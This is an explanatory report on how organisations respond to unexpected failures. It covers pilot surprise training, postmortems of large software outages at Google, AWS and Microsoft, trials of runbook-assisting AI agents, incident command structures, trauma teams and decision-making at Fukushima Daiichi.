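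The calming step did not clearly work as intended. Pilots with the routine reported slightly more anxiety than the others, though this may be due to chance. The researchers could not tell which steps produced the better decisions.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has also published favourable results for a technique of this kind. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* reports that trained pilots gathered more information after unexpected events, and that classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone. Landman and colleagues caution that a 2018 report for EASA, apparently on the same project, could not show whether the technique led to better decisions, because the pilots had to concentrate on performing it properly.

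### Lasting effects and real emergencies

The large gains in the Delft experiments came from tests in the same session as the training, and Bergström and colleagues tested their groups the next day. None of these results shows whether the benefit lasts through six months of uneventful work, though people usually face a rare failure after a long stretch like that. The benefits of variable practice might last longer than those of rote practice because people remember principles better than sequences, but finding out would require a delayed test.

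The experiments also do not show that the gains carry over to real emergencies. Pilots in a simulator know that they are safe and that something will probably go wrong soon. The Delft pilots flew a type of light aircraft that they rarely or never flew at work, without the colleague and checklists they would have in an airliner. Hancock and colleagues judged that they could not formally pool the results of research on pilots and unexpected events. *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, a companion report, calls for more research on how training could produce resilient behaviour in any unexpected event.

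Real emergencies are so rare that it is hard to test directly whether training helps pilots handle them. Suppose that pilots handle 80% of real surprises well, and that better training would raise this to 90%. Researchers would need about 200 comparable events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. No airline has that many serious emergencies, but minor surprises, such as false alarms and autopilots that disconnect without warning, are far more common. If some airlines introduced varied training a year or two before others, researchers could use the detailed flight data that airlines already record to score how each crew handled these smaller events, without knowing which pilots had received the training.

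## What do outages of large software services show?

Software companies have much of the evidence that airlines lack, because large online services fail often and engineers usually write a report, called a postmortem, after each serious failure. Researchers can therefore count the methods responders used to end many ordinary outages instead of relying on a few famous ones.

### How engineers ended 152 incidents

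Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied 152 high-severity incidents at Microsoft Teams, a messaging and meeting service, over the year to May 2022. They gave each incident one root cause and one mitigation, meaning the action that restored the service, whether or not it removed the cause. In a talk on the paper, Satarin (2023) gives this breakdown of the mitigations:

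| What restored the service | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding capacity | 21.1% |
| Fix to an outside service that Teams relied on | 15.8% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Ad hoc fix by the engineer on call | 11.8% |
| Code fix | 7.9% |
| None, because the fault cleared by itself | 7.9% |

Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 21% by correcting code or configuration. Rolling back was significantly faster than making a correction by hand. Even when the cause was a bad configuration, engineers rolled back in 47% of cases and corrected the configuration in 21%.

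The study recorded how each incident ended, but not when anyone understood it. Its figures show that outages usually end by some means other than repairing the fault, but they don't show that responders in the other 79% of incidents could manage without knowing the cause. An engineer who rolls back a release at least suspects the release, and a fix to an outside service may well have removed the cause in someone else's system.

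Ad hoc fixes, the closest category in the table to improvisation, were used in about one incident in eight. Improvisation could be more common than that, because engineers may also have had to work out how to add capacity or undo a change.

In the incidents that Ghosh and colleagues studied, poor documentation or procedures, slow deployment and manual work together delayed mitigation in 30% of cases, even after engineers had identified the cause. A complex root cause delayed it in 7.2%. The reason for the delay was unclear in another 27.6%, and if complex causes were behind all of these, they delayed more incidents than the other problems did. The researchers also left out about 35% of incidents because those incidents lacked a complete postmortem, and these may have included some of the most confusing ones.

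Microsoft's engineers also write troubleshooting guides, which list the steps for investigating and ending familiar kinds of incident. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues matched more than 4,000 of these guides to 17,000 incidents. They found that engineers used the guides widely and that the guides significantly reduced the effort of mitigation, although many were incomplete or badly organised. Some of this reduction may arise because engineers tend to write guides for recurring faults, which are easier to handle even without a guide. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) similarly classifies high-severity incidents in services that run AI models.

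### Four generic mitigations

Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer who used to research software engineering, explains in *Dear researchers* why engineers so often act before they are sure of the cause. During an incident they want the system healthy again as soon as possible, whereas in debugging they want to find the fault and remove it permanently. Responders therefore undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. Errors that begin five minutes after a release are reason enough to undo it.

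To roll back, an engineer finds the last change before the trouble began and uses the deployment tool to reinstall the earlier version, ideally on a few machines first. The company must have kept that version and a record of what changed and when. Rollback can fail if the new version has changed the stored data, because the old version may not be able to read it. Satarin says large services usually try to keep rollback possible for this reason.

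Companies also release changes in stages so that there is less to undo, but the software that controls the stages can fail. Microsoft normally sends changes to its login service through five groups of machines over several days. According to The Stack, a hidden defect in the release system once sent a change to all five groups at once.

In a traffic shift, engineers redirect users' requests from a faulty site to healthy ones, which need spare capacity and up-to-date copies of the data. If two sites each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other receives 120% of what it can handle. If one of three sites running at 60% fails, the remaining two would each run at 90%.

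A traffic shift can also succeed technically without helping users. When Microsoft moved Teams traffic during an outage in January 2024, the move "did not provide the immediate relief intended" in the Americas, according to a notice posted by WesternU (2024), and the incident lasted more than ten hours. In October 2025, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem there returned incorrect account data and locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to keep working if that subsystem did not respond, but not if it returned incorrect data.

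Load shedding means refusing or delaying some requests so that the service can handle the rest. Engineers rank the types of request by urgency, set a limit, hold back the least urgent work and raise the limit gradually as the queues empty. They must build the limits and the ranking before an outage. During the same outage, AWS held back background jobs on Lambda, which runs small programs for customers, to prioritise requests whose senders were waiting for an answer.

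Senders often retry refused requests. If a service refuses 400 requests a second and each sender retries twice, it may receive up to 800 extra requests a second. Limits on requests can also prolong an outage for customers. After AWS could start new virtual servers again, many customers still could not get one because of limits its engineers had set.

The last of the four is to switch off a feature. Developers give the program a setting that it checks before running the feature. When engineers change the setting, the change spreads to every machine and the program skips the feature. This works only if the rest of the service can run without the feature, and it removes any protection the feature gave. Switching off a fraud check, for example, lets fraudulent payments through along with honest ones. Responders also have to know which feature to switch off, so this needs more diagnosis than the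 other three.

Sometimes responders have to invent a mitigation of this kind. In April 2026 the social network Bluesky suffered an outage after a new internal service began sending requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items. Each item required a separate network connection, and the machines ran out of ports, the numbers that computers use to tell connections apart. The resulting flood of error messages used up memory, and the programs kept crashing. Bluesky's engineers changed the code to pick a random local address for each connection instead of always using the same one, which allowed far more connections. One of them, Jim Calabro, described the change as "insane but did the job". The service recovered before the engineers had found the underlying cause, and they later removed the change.

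Like the prepared mitigations, this fix relieved a shortage without revealing its cause. It was also easy to undo, which fits the earlier hypothesis that improvisation works better in reversible steps. But this is one case, and Hochstein picked it because it was striking.

### A prepared switch at Google

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check to Service Control, the software that enforces limits on customers' use of its cloud services. Engineers released it region by region and saw no trouble, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. According to Google's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields was added at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June to a database that copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

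Google had released the code in stages, but the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once. A staged release protects against faults that appear as soon as the code arrives, and this one appeared two weeks later.

According to the copy of Google's report published by its customer Ventrata, engineers were investigating within two minutes and had identified the cause within ten. Google had a "red button" to switch off the faulty part of Service Control. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the button was ready to use about 25 minutes after the outage began and that engineers had applied it everywhere within 40. Even with a prepared switch, engineers therefore took about half an hour to apply the fix after identifying the cause.

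Most regions recovered within two hours, according to thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*. The us-central1 region, in the middle of the United States, took the longest because restarting programs caused the "herd effect" described earlier, which the red button could not prevent.

### A missing recovery procedure at AWS

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 with a blank entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Two copies of a program were updating the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old version of the address over a newer one. The other then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the entry blank. Neither copy could repair the entry, so engineers fixed it by hand.

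The engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. By then the failure had damaged some of their own tools, which they repaired first. They restored the address at 2:25 a.m., but the queue of servers waiting to re-register then jammed, and AWS had no recovery procedure for that.

Clearing the jam led to another problem, because so many updates had piled up that the network settings for new virtual servers arrived late. A program that removes unhealthy machines tested some servers before their settings arrived, so it kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. The extra work slowed the program, which triggered an automatic traffic shift that took more working equipment out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m., and engineers turned off the automatic shift at 9:36.

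The table shows the main actions in both outages. Neither company says for every action whether it had prepared that action in advance, so some entries in the last column are inferences.

| Outage | Time from the start | What engineers did | Prepared or devised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 to 40 minutes | Switched off the faulty check | Prepared |
| Google | After 40 minutes | Slowed the restarts and sent traffic elsewhere | Probably familiar methods, combined on the day |
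| AWS | 1 hour 27 minutes | Reconnected some internal services and repaired key tools | Probably devised |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | Restored the database's address | Manual repair after the automation failed |
| AWS | 4 hours 26 minutes | Held back new work and began restarting selected machines | Devised |
| AWS | 9 hours 48 minutes | Turned off the automatic traffic shift | Probably an existing control, used for an unforeseen problem |

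In both outages, engineers found the original cause quickly and spent most of their time on its after-effects. AWS restored the database's address 18% of the way through a 14.5-hour outage. Google had the switch in place after about a fifth of the time its slowest location took to recover. A runbook for the original fault would have shortened only the first part of each outage, while one for safely restarting a huge service would have helped with the rest, whatever the original cause.

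This pattern may be less common than these two cases suggest. They became famous partly because they were long, and an outage is more likely to be long if the first fix is not enough.

The comparison also does not show that prepared responses work better than improvised ones, since the AWS engineers faced a harder problem. An outsider cannot tell how well they improvised, because AWS does not say what they tried before they found the steps that worked, or whether any of it made things worse.

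In response, AWS is building tests of how the server-tracking software recovers, and it plans to limit how much equipment an automatic traffic shift can take out of service.

### Watching responders at work

Company reports explain in detail what failed but usually say little about how the engineers worked out what was wrong. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, wrote his 2015 master's thesis on how teams resolve internet outages under pressure. His recorded talk *How Your Systems Keep Running Day After Day* (IT Revolution, 2017) introduces a larger project, the STELLA report. Over a year, researchers including David Woods closely studied one incident at each of IBM, Etsy and the trading exchange IEX.

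The companies differed greatly in size and business, but the researchers found six themes common to all three incidents. One was the effort required to coordinate the people involved. Another was that engineers can use a review after an incident to correct their understanding of the system.

According to Allspaw, that understanding is always incomplete because engineers never see the software itself. They see graphs, logs and the results of commands on a screen, and have to infer the rest. Each engineer comes to understand the software differently. Woods and Allspaw reported in ACM Queue in 2019 that people often say "I didn't know it worked that way" during or after an incident.

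According to Allspaw, responders typically ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. They also ask whether an action would help or make things worse, whether the problem is really over, whom else to call, and whether someone is attacking them. A runbook can list whom to call and may help with some of the other questions. But most of the questions concern the state of the system at that moment, which nobody can write down in advance.

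Marisa Grayson, whose research Woods and Allspaw summarise, charted the explanations that responders considered during incidents. Responders usually had several at once, kept revising them, and sometimes had to abandon one they thought they had confirmed. Something similar happened during Bluesky's outage, when Calabro saw signs of trouble at an outside network provider and announced on the company's status page that this was the problem. The signs were real but had nothing to do with the outage.

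Adding people helps to generate explanations, but coordinating them takes effort, especially when they communicate by chat and cannot see one another. Laura Maguire, writing in the same issue, found shortcomings in the usual ways of managing this coordination, including appointing an incident commander.

These studies are good evidence of what the work involves but weaker evidence of what makes it succeed, because they cover few incidents and have no comparison group. Woods and Allspaw conclude that the capacity to adapt lies in people, and that any software system will eventually fail without them. The AWS outage fits this view, since the automation could not repair the address and later removed healthy equipment. But this is partly due to selection, because when automation deals with a fault by itself, there is often no incident to study.

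### AI agents that use and revise runbooks

Companies are now trying out AI agents (language models that can use tools such as log searches) as assistants to responders. Hochstein calls these agents "hit-and-miss". They sometimes find the problem and are sometimes far off, and it is hard to tell which from their answers. Responders therefore have to weigh an agent's diagnosis alongside other uncertain evidence.

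D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried an agent with a team of eight engineers at AWS who ran a data-reporting service. When a ticket reporting a problem arrived, the agent searched the team's runbooks, looked at logs if it needed to, and posted advice, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers still made the decisions. In the second half of the 17-week trial, another agent read each ticket after it was closed and compared the first agent's advice with what the engineers had done. It treated differences as gaps in the runbook and suggested edits for the engineers to review.

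D'Antonio and Xie's figures show that tickets stayed open longer on average in the second phase of the trial than in the first, which does not support their claim that the team resolved problems faster. The average rose from 4.2 days to 4.7 for automatic alarm tickets and from 7.8 days to 9.6 for customer tickets. The trial also had no earlier period without an agent for comparison.

The suggested edits did not visibly lead to more runbook updates either. According to the paper's tables, engineers made 28 updates for 77 tickets (0.36 per ticket) in the first phase and 21 for 155 tickets (0.14 per ticket) in the second, when the agent was proposing edits. They had twice as many tickets in the second phase, so they may have had less time to write. The agent could still have improved individual pages, but nobody measured whether the new text helped anyone in a later incident.

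The most useful finding on unexpected failures is an anecdote. A few problems had causes that nobody on the team had seen before, and for these the agent offered little beyond generic advice. When an internal software library misbehaved, the agent found a loosely related runbook about "dependency issues", which was not much help. This mistake resembles that of the trainees who picked a checklist for the wrong condition. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. A newer model might reason better about an unfamiliar fault, but it would still have no runbook to find.

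The agent also once suggested adding a step to check a log file that did not exist, and an engineer caught the mistake in review. If agents could edit runbooks without review, such a mistake could mislead the next person on call. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because doing so can reinforce a wrong answer.

Benchmarks allow more controlled comparisons. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the root cause and the mitigation of an incident from its description. It uses public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub, without the sentences that give the answer away.

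In some ways this is much easier than a real outage. The descriptions come from engineers who already know what happened and have left out most irrelevant signals. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports that lacked a root cause or a mitigation, so incidents that nobody managed to explain are missing. The model does not act on the system, so it never has to respond when its first attempt fails. Because the correct answer is whatever the engineers did, an equally good alternative might count as an error.

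To test runbooks, researchers would need a running system. They could give the same agent the same faults with a suitable runbook, with a misleading one and with none, and measure how long the service was down and how much damage the agent did. If they injected only single faults and stopped measuring once the agent removed them, they would miss the hardest part of the AWS outage, which began after engineers had repaired the original fault. They would have to keep customers' requests arriving while the system restarted, and include some faults that none of the runbooks covered.

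## Who should have authority during the response?

A responder with a suitable runbook or a good idea still needs permission to act on it. Someone has to be able to stop the system, someone has to choose the technical remedy, and someone has to coordinate the responders and deal with outside parties such as customers and governments. Organisations often give all three powers to whoever is in charge, although each requires different knowledge.

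Someone who decides whether to stop a system has to recognise danger and know that stopping leads to a safe state, but does not need to know the cause. Someone who chooses a remedy has to understand the fault, or at least know which actions might contain it. A coordinator may understand the technology only roughly, but has to know who is doing what, which jobs nobody has taken on, and whom to inform.

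The powers also differ in how many people can safely hold them. On the aircraft carriers, any sailor on deck could suspend flying, and two sailors doing so at once did no harm. But two engineers who choose remedies separately can undo each other's work, and two coordinators can send the same person to different places. An organisation can write down beforehand who may make each consequential decision during a response. These are called decision rights. Knight Capital had no clear decision right for disconnecting its servers from the market.

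### The Incident Command System

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the best-known scheme for arranging authority in an emergency. According to *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System*, a federally funded programme in Southern California created it for severe wildfires, and the United States later officially adopted it for all hazards and all responders. Software companies have also adopted it.

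An incident commander coordinates the response and assigns tasks, usually without doing the technical work. The first qualified person to arrive takes this role and is responsible for everything until she hands parts of it to others. An operations section does the work on the ground, a planning section tracks the incident and the available resources, a logistics section finds supplies and facilities, and a finance section handles the costs. Vendrell explains that one person can manage all of these in a small incident. The commander may also appoint a safety officer, who can halt dangerous work at once.

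FEMA, the American disaster agency, lists a "manageable span of control" among the system's characteristics. Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor, and the usual guideline is about five. When a supervisor has more, the commander adds a layer. With five people per supervisor, a commander and two layers make 31 people, and a third layer brings the total to 156. Each layer adds a step between the people who see the fire and the person who decides where to send the engines.

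If a more senior or better qualified person arrives, she does not automatically take over. The outgoing commander first briefs her on the situation and the plan, and then they tell everyone who is in charge. This prevents a period with two commanders or none.

According to FEMA, off-site centres support the commander by coordinating agencies and finding resources, senior groups set policy and allocate resources when they are scarce, and a joint information system keeps public messages consistent. Where several agencies have legal authority, they can form a unified command and set objectives together. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* judges that this worked in 2005, and includes a shared location and a common understanding among the conditions for success. But it also lists the roles of two senior federal officials as unresolved, so unified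 command did not settle every question of authority.

### Improvising within a command structure

*The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001), a study of a fire department that used ICS, found that the structure was quite flexible in practice and left room for improvisation, despite its fixed roles and chain of command. Commanders expanded the organisation as a fire grew, and firefighters switched roles when the work changed. A decision could pass to someone with more relevant expertise without any change in formal rank. If an approach failed, the crew could regroup and try a different one.

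The department also let firefighters improvise with tools, rules and routines, as long as they kept to the overall objectives and did not endanger other crews. Bigley and Roberts call this constrained improvisation. It depended on a shared understanding of the fire, because a crew that cuts a hole in a roof needs to know who is underneath. The study shows that a command structure and improvisation can coexist, but without a comparison group it can't establish whether this department put out fires better than others.

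Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied nine disasters that involved FEMA's urban search-and-rescue teams. They found that the Incident Command System (ICS) works best when its users already form a community, the demands are routine for them, and few new groups and working methods emerge during the response. An unexpected failure is not routine, and it often brings together responders who don't know each other. Buck and colleagues found ICS useful for a range of emergency work, but doubted that the government could make it the basis for managing every phase of every disaster.

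The two studies are compatible because the firefighters had trained together and knew the system well. A company that copies the job titles without the joint training should probably expect less benefit from them.

### How trauma teams pass the lead

In some hospitals, authority over a patient's treatment can pass from one person to another within minutes. For *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Katherine Klein, Ziegert and colleagues interviewed 33 people at a busy American trauma centre and spent over 250 hours watching staff treat about 175 patients. Each team forms when a patient arrives, usually lasts 15 to 60 minutes, and may include people who have never worked together.

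Three doctors can lead the team: a resident, a more experienced fellow doing an extra year of training, and the attending surgeon, who is the most senior. Only one leads at a time. A senior doctor can take over from a junior one at any moment, but not the other way round. In one case, the surgeon sat about eight feet from the bed while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned, the surgeon walked over, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and procedures, and went back to his chair.

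Senior doctors were more likely to take over if the case was urgent or unfamiliar, and less likely if they trusted the junior. Some took over because they liked to be in control. To let a junior lead, seniors also had to trust themselves to fix any mistake the junior made, which fits the earlier hypothesis that people can experiment more safely when a step is reversible. A standard manual for roughly the first ten minutes of treatment made seniors more comfortable letting a junior lead. Nurses ranked below the residents, but they could tell a resident to stop or could fetch the surgeon.

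When a problem is new, authority at the trauma centre moves up the hierarchy, whereas in the organisations that La Porte and Consolini described, it moved to people with relevant experience, whatever their rank. In both cases, people defer to expertise. The two differ because the hospital's most experienced doctor is also its most senior and is usually a few steps from the patient, so the hospital largely avoids Perrow's dilemma between local knowledge and central control. A company whose senior managers are hundreds of kilometres from the equipment cannot copy this arrangement.

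Klein and colleagues saw few conflicts or errors, but they did not compare patients' outcomes with those at other hospitals. Most injuries that are new to a resident are familiar to the surgeon, so the study provides little evidence about problems that are new to everyone.

### When nobody knows who the expert is

A team can only defer to an expert it can identify. Trauma staff use years of training as a guide to expertise. On United 232, a training pilot who was flying as a passenger offered his help, so the captain did not have to look for him. In an unfamiliar failure, the person with the knowledge the team needs may be junior and unaware that she can help.

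This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, according to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter from the interim report of a Japanese government inquiry. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, the plant's staff had to find an inlet on the outside of the turbine building so that a fire engine could pump water into the Unit 1 reactor. Workers began searching for it among wrecked cars at about two in the morning, but gave up. Staff going through the site plans identified a man who had helped install the firefighting equipment there. He went out with the next party, and they found the inlet behind a bent shutter frame.

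The plant had lost far more time because no team was responsible for using fire engines. The site manager, Masao Yoshida, had told his staff to consider using them at about 5:12 the previous afternoon. His emergency centre had 12 teams, but their duties covered only situations that planners had foreseen. The operations team was responsible for the indoor pipes, the firefighting team for putting out fires and rescuing people, and the recovery team for repairs. No team thought the order was meant for it, so nobody seriously took it up for almost nine hours. The plant eventually had to rely on contractors because none of the company's own employees there could operate the engines.

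According to the inquiry, the delay also occurred because both the plant's emergency centre and head office wrongly believed that Unit 1's backup cooling was working. Someone assigned to the fire engines might therefore still have given the work low priority, but she could at least have found the inlet and the drivers that evening, before radiation made the work more dangerous.

A coordinator can prevent this kind of failure without being the expert. She can ask who has worked on the equipment and make a named person responsible for each order.

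### The seawater decision

By the afternoon of 12 March, the fire engines had used up their fresh water, and Yoshida ordered his staff to inject seawater into Unit 1. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the hoses when the new line was almost ready. The workers laid the line again amid radioactive debris, and seawater started to flow at about 7:04 p.m. An hour earlier, the industry minister had ordered the company, TEPCO, to fill the reactor with seawater.

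The prime minister and his advisers did not know that the injection had begun, and were discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. According to the inquiry, which called its account of this meeting tentative, the head of the Nuclear Safety Commission and a TEPCO executive both advised that water had to come first, even if it was seawater. The prime minister was not fully convinced, and the meeting adjourned briefly so that officials could look for answers.

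The executive telephoned Yoshida with some questions, learned that the water was already flowing, and asked him to stop it until the prime minister had agreed. Managers at head office agreed. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* explains that they felt they could not inject seawater without the prime minister's approval, and that the executive expected only a short pause.

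Yoshida feared he might not be able to restart the injection. He quietly told the man in charge of it to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered a halt loudly enough for the whole room to hear. The water kept flowing. The prime minister soon approved the injection, and at about 8:20 p.m. Yoshida announced that it would resume.

He was right to continue, given what he knew. An interruption could have let the fuel overheat further, and no technical adviser had given him a reason to stop. But his decision may not have made much difference. The inquiry thought that much of the core had probably melted by early that morning, some 16 hours before the seawater arrived. The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013) reported TEPCO's finding that some of the water from the fire engines went into pipes that did not lead to the cores of Units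 1 to 3.

The secrecy was also risky. For about an hour, most people in the emergency centre and at head office believed that Unit 1 was getting no water, and they could have made other decisions because of that belief. An organisation should not have to rely on a manager who is willing to deceive his superiors.

Head office's instruction would have taken the reactor further from a safe state, even though it sounds like a use of the power to stop. Managers in Tokyo in effect overruled the choice of remedy because of a problem with outside coordination. They also treated the absence of a decision as a reason to suspend the cooling. Decision rights should therefore cover what responders do while their superiors are still deciding, and for cooling a reactor the sensible default is to continue.

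### A local decision that went wrong

The people on the spot should not always decide, as events at the same plant showed a few hours later. Early on 13 March, the cooling pump at Unit 3 was running below its normal speed, and the operators worried that it would break down. They planned to open a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure, and then switch to a weaker fire pump. They discussed this with some members of the operations team at the emergency centre, who agreed on condition that the valve could be opened from the control room.

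At 2:42 a.m. the operators stopped the cooling pump before they had checked that the valve would open. The valve did not open, probably because the batteries were too weak, although there was enough power to light its indicator lamp. Within about an hour the pressure had risen to more than six times what the fire pump could deliver, and the operators could not restart the cooling pump.

Yoshida did not learn of this until 3:55. The people who had discussed the plan were so absorbed in the problem that they did not tell their section chief at first. When they did, he misheard "shudo" (manual) as "jido" (automatic), so the plant and head office believed that the pump had stopped by itself. The Japan Times reports that the pump may have been delivering less water before the operators stopped it, so the decision could have done less harm than it seems. The episode still shows that local knowledge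 can be wrong too, and that a local decision can leave the coordinator relying on a pump that has stopped.

### Is a single commander a bottleneck?

Laura Maguire thinks that software companies rely too heavily on the incident commander. In her ACM Queue article, she accepts that the role may suit slow or predictable incidents that involve few people. But in a fast and unfamiliar incident, the commander has to direct everyone's work while following the technical details well enough to anticipate what comes next. Each job takes attention from the other, so decisions fall behind events.

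Maguire describes an outage in which responders proposed eight explanations and discarded five of them in less than seven minutes. If a commander had spent one minute approving each investigation, the approvals alone would have taken eight minutes. New arrivals add to the load by interrupting the others to ask for a briefing.

Responders often cope by moving to a private chat, or side channel, where a few of them can think without interruption. Companies tend to treat this as a breach of discipline and try to prevent it. Maguire would rather let these subgroups form and help them report back to the main response. Maguire goes further in *How Many Is Too Much*, a set of slides for software engineers, telling them they will probably want to "rethink the need for an Incident Commander". Maguire (2023) also points out in *An Organizational Response to Incidents* that most people in a response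 are following directions, so companies should train them as well as the commander.

The usual reply is that without a commander nobody sees the whole situation. A resident at the trauma centre compared the ideal leader to someone watching a football game from the press box, who can see errors anywhere on the field. A fellow there said that an emergency without a leader "just runs horribly". The Unit 3 operators' discussion was in effect a side channel, and it left the site manager with a false understanding of the situation for over an hour. Maguire acknowledges that side channels cut the other participants off from what the subgroup is doing.

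Much of the disagreement goes away if the commander does not choose the remedy. Engineers can then test explanations without asking her, and she can concentrate on who is working on what and whether two fixes might conflict. She may still become overloaded in a large incident, but she can then hand part of the coordination to deputies, as ICS is designed to allow. Neither side has compared similar outages with and without a commander, so it is unclear how much the role slows or speeds up the response.

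### An arrangement for each power

Every front-line responder who can see the danger should be able to stop operations without permission, and without punishment for a false alarm, wherever stopping leads to a safe state. Suppose a needless stop loses one hour of service and a failure left running loses 20. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile once the chance of a real failure exceeds 5%, and a responder will often be that sure well before she could convince a manager. Organisations should also list the things that nobody may stop alone, such as a reactor's last working cooling pump, and require responders to check that the replacement works before stopping them. The evidence for this arrangement is moderately good. The carriers, Knight and Unit 3 all support it and the reasoning is simple, but nobody has tested it in an experiment.

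One technical lead at a time should choose the remedy. She should be close to the system and should hand over openly when someone better placed arrives. Managers and officials elsewhere can advise her, but should overrule her only on matters the organisation has listed in advance, such as actions that endanger people outside the site. This advice has weaker support, from observations of one trauma centre and one fire department, and from a few decisions at Fukushima whose effects remain uncertain. None of these sources shows how to choose the lead when the fault is new to everyone.

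A single coordinator should assign an owner to every task, track what each group is doing, and shield the technical lead from outside demands. She should know about each fix, but fixes should not need her approval. The evidence for this arrangement is fairly good for fires and other emergencies that crews have practised together. It is weakest for unexpected failures, because Buck and colleagues found that the Incident Command System (ICS) works best on routine demands, and Maguire's criticism concerns incidents that are not routine.

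## How many responders are needed, and with which skills?

An unfamiliar failure soon needs more people than a technical lead and a coordinator. In *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, Woods and Patterson (2000) describe an escalation principle, by which the responders' work grows as the trouble grows. A spreading fault sets off more alarms and changes more readings, so the responders have more to watch and explain. They also have to protect the parts that still work, change their plans, and check whether each action helped. They need people who know other parts of the system, and they have to warn everyone the trouble may affect. Diagnosis, repair, briefing newcomers and informing outsiders therefore tend to peak together.

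When a space shuttle developed a hydraulic leak, the most urgent decision needed only a few people and a written limit, but the number of people involved kept growing afterwards. Several minutes after launch, a controller on the ground noticed that one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units was losing fluid. The controllers quickly calculated the rate of the leak, found it was below the limit planners had set for aborting the flight, and let the shuttle continue to orbit. They then decided to shut down the power units in a different order from the planned one to learn more about the leak. Controllers of other systems began asking how the leak affected them, as did the engineers who had designed the units. A series of meetings followed on whether to change the docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth.

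New arrivals are of little use until someone briefs them, as Maguire points out in ACM Queue (2019). If a briefing takes ten minutes and six specialists arrive one at a time, somebody spends an hour briefing them. Mission control reduced this briefing time in two ways. Controllers could overhear one another on shared audio channels, so many already knew about the leak. On-call staff also studied the state of the mission before anything went wrong.

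Woods and Patterson drew the principle from watching real and simulated incidents in several fields. It explains why a team that copes easily with routine faults can suddenly be too small, but nobody can use it to calculate how many people a given failure will need.

### A shared support group

Teams can share responders to get more people for hard incidents. Cook and Long (2021), in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response*, studied a software company that did this. Each of its development teams had an engineer on call for that team's part of the system. This per-team arrangement broke down when several difficult incidents overlapped, and the engineers who responded were burning out.

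Some experienced engineers then formed a support group, which started with eight engineers and managers from various teams (Cook and Allspaw, 2021, *On adaptive capacity in incident response*). Members took week-long turns on call, and the member on call joined an incident if it had lasted a long time or was affecting customers badly. The group met weekly to review recent incidents and adjust its methods.

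At first, the incident commander had to ask for the group's help. Responders often asked late or not at all, because they were absorbed in the problem or too sure they could solve it. So a member of the group wrote a program that paged the engineer on call once an incident passed a certain length or severity. The program is in effect a very short runbook, and it works for unexpected failures because nobody has to diagnose anything before help arrives.

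Members' on-call time came out of their own teams' working time. In a team of five, a member who was on call one week in eight took away at most 2.5% of that time, but the team still had the same amount of work to do. Members planned lighter work for their week on call, and in practice they followed every incident so that they could join quickly.

Over time, some members left and the others had to be on call more often. If a group of eight shrinks to four, the share of working time lost by each team of five that still has a member in the group doubles to 5%. The company still gives up one engineer's time in total, but that time comes from fewer teams. The company responded by recruiting and training new members, starting an apprenticeship, and offering money and credit towards promotion. It also set term limits and excused members from their own teams' on-call duties.

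Cook and Allspaw report that the group helped to end some incidents sooner, but they give no figures for the time saved. Other senior engineers could also keep working during a serious incident, because they knew that someone suitable would respond. The evidence comes from one company, with no comparison group. Cook and Long also interpret the case as support for Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, but a single success is a weak test of that theory.

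Cook and Long recommend the arrangement for events that are frequent but unpredictably severe. The group gets little practice if serious incidents are very rare, and it has no spare time to offer if they are constant.

Sharing also fails if everyone needs help at once. Suppose ten teams share one support engineer and each needs her 2% of the time. If their incidents are independent, two or more teams will need her at once only about 1.6% of the time. But if all ten teams rely on the same database and it fails, they may all need her at once.

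### The shift technical advisor

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants had to add an engineer, the shift technical advisor, to every shift to advise the shift supervisor during an accident. In a letter to the plants, the NRC (1979) explained that people with engineering competence should be on site both to assess accidents as they happened and to study operating experience.

Someone who is not operating the controls has time to check whether the crew's explanation fits all the readings. By Perrow's account, the crucial insight at Three Mile Island came from someone who arrived late. The advisor's job was to provide that kind of fresh view from the start.

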